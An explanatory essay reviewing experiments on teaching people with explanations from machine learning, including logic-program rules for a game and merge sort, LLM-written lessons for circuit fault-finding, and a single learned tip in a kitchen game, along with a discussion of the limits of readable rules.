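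The other limit is the effort of using a rule. An explanation can't help if its rule takes as much effort as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues measure effort by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind. A board takes ten symbols, nine for the squares and one for the board itself. Finding one possible move takes 34: 12 to state the problem, 21 to hold the old and new boards together, and 1 to note that the move is allowed. The rule for winning in one doesn't reduce the effort because it describes what people would do anyway, but the rule for winning in two does because people can count pairs instead of imagining each of the opponent's replies.

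The window fits the results, but Ai and colleagues set its limits partly from those same results. They based their estimate of two rules on how much of the hardest strategy participants could describe after the trial. Each limit also rests on a single kind of position. Positions that take three moves to win require more looking ahead as well as a longer explanation, and either could have caused the harm. A stronger test would estimate the limits in one group of people and use them to predict the results in another. The researchers also ran the trial with students, but the main analysis included only nine, two of whom received no explanations.

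### Teaching the simpler skill first

If an explanation is too complex, a teacher can split it into parts and start with an easier part. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, a method for putting items in order. Merging combines two rows that are already in order by repeatedly comparing the first item left in each row and taking the smaller. Merge sort applies this to longer and longer rows. Starting from 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it makes the rows (4, 6), (2, 5) and (1, 3), merges the first two into (2, 4, 5, 6), and merges the result with (1, 3).

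Participants had to arrange pictures of fruit by weight, comparing two at a time on a balance. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Half of the people in each order received explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned. The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average, about 20 in each of the four groups.

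People who learned merging first sorted more accurately in the final test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had expected no significant effect on merging, because the learned rules were no easier to follow than an ordinary solution.

They explain the effect of order by the number of possible programs to search. A system that has already learned to merge can learn to sort with three rules built from eight relations, which gives roughly $8^3 = 512$ possible programs. A system that hasn't learned to merge needs five rules built from six relations, which gives roughly $6^5 = 7{,}776$. The explanation assumes that people search for rules much as the system does.

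A simpler explanation is that sorting may have been less fresh in the memory of people who learned it first. The final test was on sorting for everyone. People who had learned merging first took the test right after practising sorting, while the others had moved on to merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that a lesson's position in the sequence can affect memory, and their design can't separate this effect from the benefit of learning the easier skill first.

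They also compared each person's use of the balance with 24 versions of known sorting methods. Among the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like quicksort at least once in practice and 13 did so in the test. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into those lighter and heavier than it, and then sorts each part. No lesson had covered quicksort, so these people appear to have discovered it themselves. However, the test had eight sorting problems and the practice only four, which gave people twice as many chances to use any method. As a share of all attempts, quicksort rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, merge sort became more common instead, so the explanations of merging did not obviously lead people to use merging.

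### Finding a fault in a circuit

In these studies, people turned the learned programs into explanations by hand. For the 2025 experiment, Ai and colleagues used language models to do this. The researchers wanted to teach people to choose the test that gives the most information, a strategy that works in many settings.

Suppose one of eight parts in a circuit is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the culprit. A test divides them into two groups and shows which group contains the fault. If the smaller group holds a fraction $q$ of the suspects, the test provides on average

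$$-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information.

| How the test divides eight suspects | Information |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 bits |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 bits |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits |

The rule is to choose the test that divides the suspect parts as evenly as possible. With eight suspect parts, three even splits always find the fault, because they leave four parts, then two, then one. Checking the parts one at a time takes 4.4 tests on average. Working out how a test would divide the parts is the hard step in a real circuit, because current can reach a bulb by several routes.

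A logic-based learner called Hopper worked out the strategy as five small programs, each learned from a single circuit. The first finds the parts whose current all passes through a given point. The others use it to split the circuit at that point, count the parts in each group, find the most even split and identify the best test. Two language models specialised in code then described the programs in English, and another model combined their descriptions into a lesson. Language models scored the results, and the researchers chose the final one from the top quarter.

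They recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. Of the 144 people left, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the machine-written lessons and 42 received short lessons by experts. All three groups got feedback on their practice answers. Each person then chose the first test to make in 15 problems: five with circuits, five with blocked water pipes and five with a number to find in an ordered list. A choice scored 1 if it gave as much information as any available test, and 0 if it gave none.

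The type of lesson had no significant effect on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). With groups of this size, a test would usually detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one, so the lessons may have helped a little.

The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. Among them, those who received the expert lessons outperformed those without explanations on circuits by 1.08 standard deviations, and those with machine-written lessons by 0.97. These differences are large, but they come from an exploratory analysis of about 19 people per group, and the researchers also tried several other ways of dividing the participants. If "first trial" means the first test problem, it came after the lessons, so the lessons could have influenced who did well on it. A new experiment would have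 to confirm the benefit.

Three language models acting as judges had rated machine-written explanations above the hand-made ones from the Island Game and sorting studies. They gave higher ratings for depth and detail, but the detail may have been the problem. The expert lesson on choosing a test is 38 words long: note the sizes of the two groups for every possible test, and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written lesson is more than 300 words long and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder" before explaining how to use them.

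Length may not have been the only problem with the machine-written lesson on splitting a circuit. The researchers judged it correct, but it appears to teach a method that fails on harder circuits. It tells people to group the parts that receive all their power from the test point, while the expert version groups the parts that send all their power through it. Both descriptions put the dividing line in the same place in a simple chain, but they can give different groups in a circuit with branches. The researchers did catch mistakes in other explanations that the judges had rated highly, including one that scored 8, 6 and 9 although its method was wrong.

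The models that wrote and judged the lessons, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may write better lessons. But researchers risk making the same mistake as the judges when they score a feature's label by how well a language model can use it.

### One tip from a learned strategy

The most successful lessons may be those that omit almost all of what the machine learned. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) reduced a learned strategy to a single sentence. They tested it on a computer game in which the player assigns kitchen jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server to finish four burgers as quickly as possible. The workers differ in how fast they chop, cook and plate, so it is sometimes best to leave one idle until a more suitable job comes up.

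The method starts with reinforcement learning, which gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in a situation $s$, as it did for the Atari agents. Every candidate tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A program goes through recorded games by people without tips, replaces their action wherever a tip applies, and adds up the $Q$ values. The winning tip is the one with the highest total,

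$$\sum_{\text{recorded decisions}} Q(s,\ \text{the action after applying the tip}).$$

The tip therefore depends on people's mistakes as well as on the best strategy. In a hypothetical example, one tip changes ten decisions per game and saves a tenth of a step each time, while another changes two decisions and saves two steps each time. The method selects the second tip because it saves four steps per game, while the first saves one. A method based only on the most common difference between people and the best strategy would select the first.

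Bastani and colleagues compared four groups of online workers. One group got no tip, one got the tip the machine learned, and one got the tip that experienced players recommended most often. The fourth got a tip from a simpler program designed to copy the best strategy without accounting for which actions mattered most.

In one version, 1,317 people played three rounds with a full staff. Of those given the machine-learned tip, "Chef should never plate", 35% played the last round perfectly, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff and four more after the chef left.

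| Tip after the chef left | Where it came from | Perfect play in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| "Server should cook twice" | Learned strategy | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | Experienced players | under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Copying the best strategy | under 1% |
| None | – | under 1% |

People without a tip needed four rounds to do as well as people with the learned tip did in their first round after the chef left. People given the tip that came from copying the best strategy did worse than people given no tip. That tip was about the end of the game, when players could no longer save much time.

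The learned tip went against what players had just discovered, which was that the server is slow at cooking and should never cook when the chef is there. Fewer people followed it than followed the experienced players' tip, which was partly right but did not go far enough. Grandmasters had similar trouble with AlphaZero's moves, but the advice here was one short instruction that people could try immediately.

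These results are stronger than those of the logic studies because the groups were much larger and one of the comparisons was with advice from experienced people, which is what a learner would normally get. However, the tip was available throughout the game, so the study didn't test whether people remembered it or could use the idea in a different kitchen. People did learn something beyond the tip, because a perfect game also required them to find the right jobs for everyone the rest of the time.

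### The limits of readable rules

Readable rules save researchers the work of finding a feature inside a network and guessing what it means. Researchers can also check explanations against the rules. In the circuit study, the researchers could reject explanations that contradicted the learned programs. Errors in an explanation of a network may be much harder to detect.

People can understand each line of a rule without understanding the rule as a whole. In the Island Game paper, Ai and colleagues describe early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. A decision tree is a series of simple questions that anyone can follow, but these trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. A person who can follow every step may still not know what idea connects the steps, or be able to remember them during a game.

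Readable learners also depend on people for much of their material. The Island Game learner and the sorting system found useful combinations of ideas, but people had supplied most of those ideas. Designers gave the Island Game learner the idea of a pair, which made the rule for winning in two short enough to teach. An earlier version without this idea learned a strategy that described winning only in terms of moves and their consequences. People also gave the sorting system ready-made actions, such as comparing two numbers.

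A rule learner's need for starting facts matters most with images. A logic program about families can begin with "Jake is the father of John", but a tissue slide comes with no such facts. Someone has to choose to describe fat cells and tumour cells, and another program has to find them, before a rule learner could discover that contact between them predicts death. The colon-cancer network started from pixels, and nobody had to identify the fat for it. Logic-based systems can work with images if people provide suitable knowledge, and one mentioned in the 2021 survey used a theory of light. But none of the four experiments started from images, so their success in teaching people doesn't extend to learning from images, which is what networks do best.

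Learning such rules can be hard even with symbolic data. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) cites a proof that logic programs in general are not PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"). This means that no efficient method can guarantee a nearly correct program in every case from a reasonable number of examples. Practical systems get around this by restricting the templates and relations they consider, which also limits what they can discover.

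In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes a program from 1990 that learned comprehensible rules for predicting local structure in proteins. Three decades later, the neural network AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of whole protein structures, but without providing readable rules. King notes that such networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally preferred, and argues that machines that do science will have to combine neural learning with logic.

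The kitchen study suggests a modest way to do this for teaching. A network can learn a strategy of any form, and researchers can then search for one readable rule that corrects the mistake that most hurts people's performance. Bastani and colleagues could test this in a small game because they knew the perfect strategy and could list every possible tip. For tissue slides or chess, someone would first have to decide which conditions a tip may mention, and the search would miss any tip that depends on a condition nobody had thought of.
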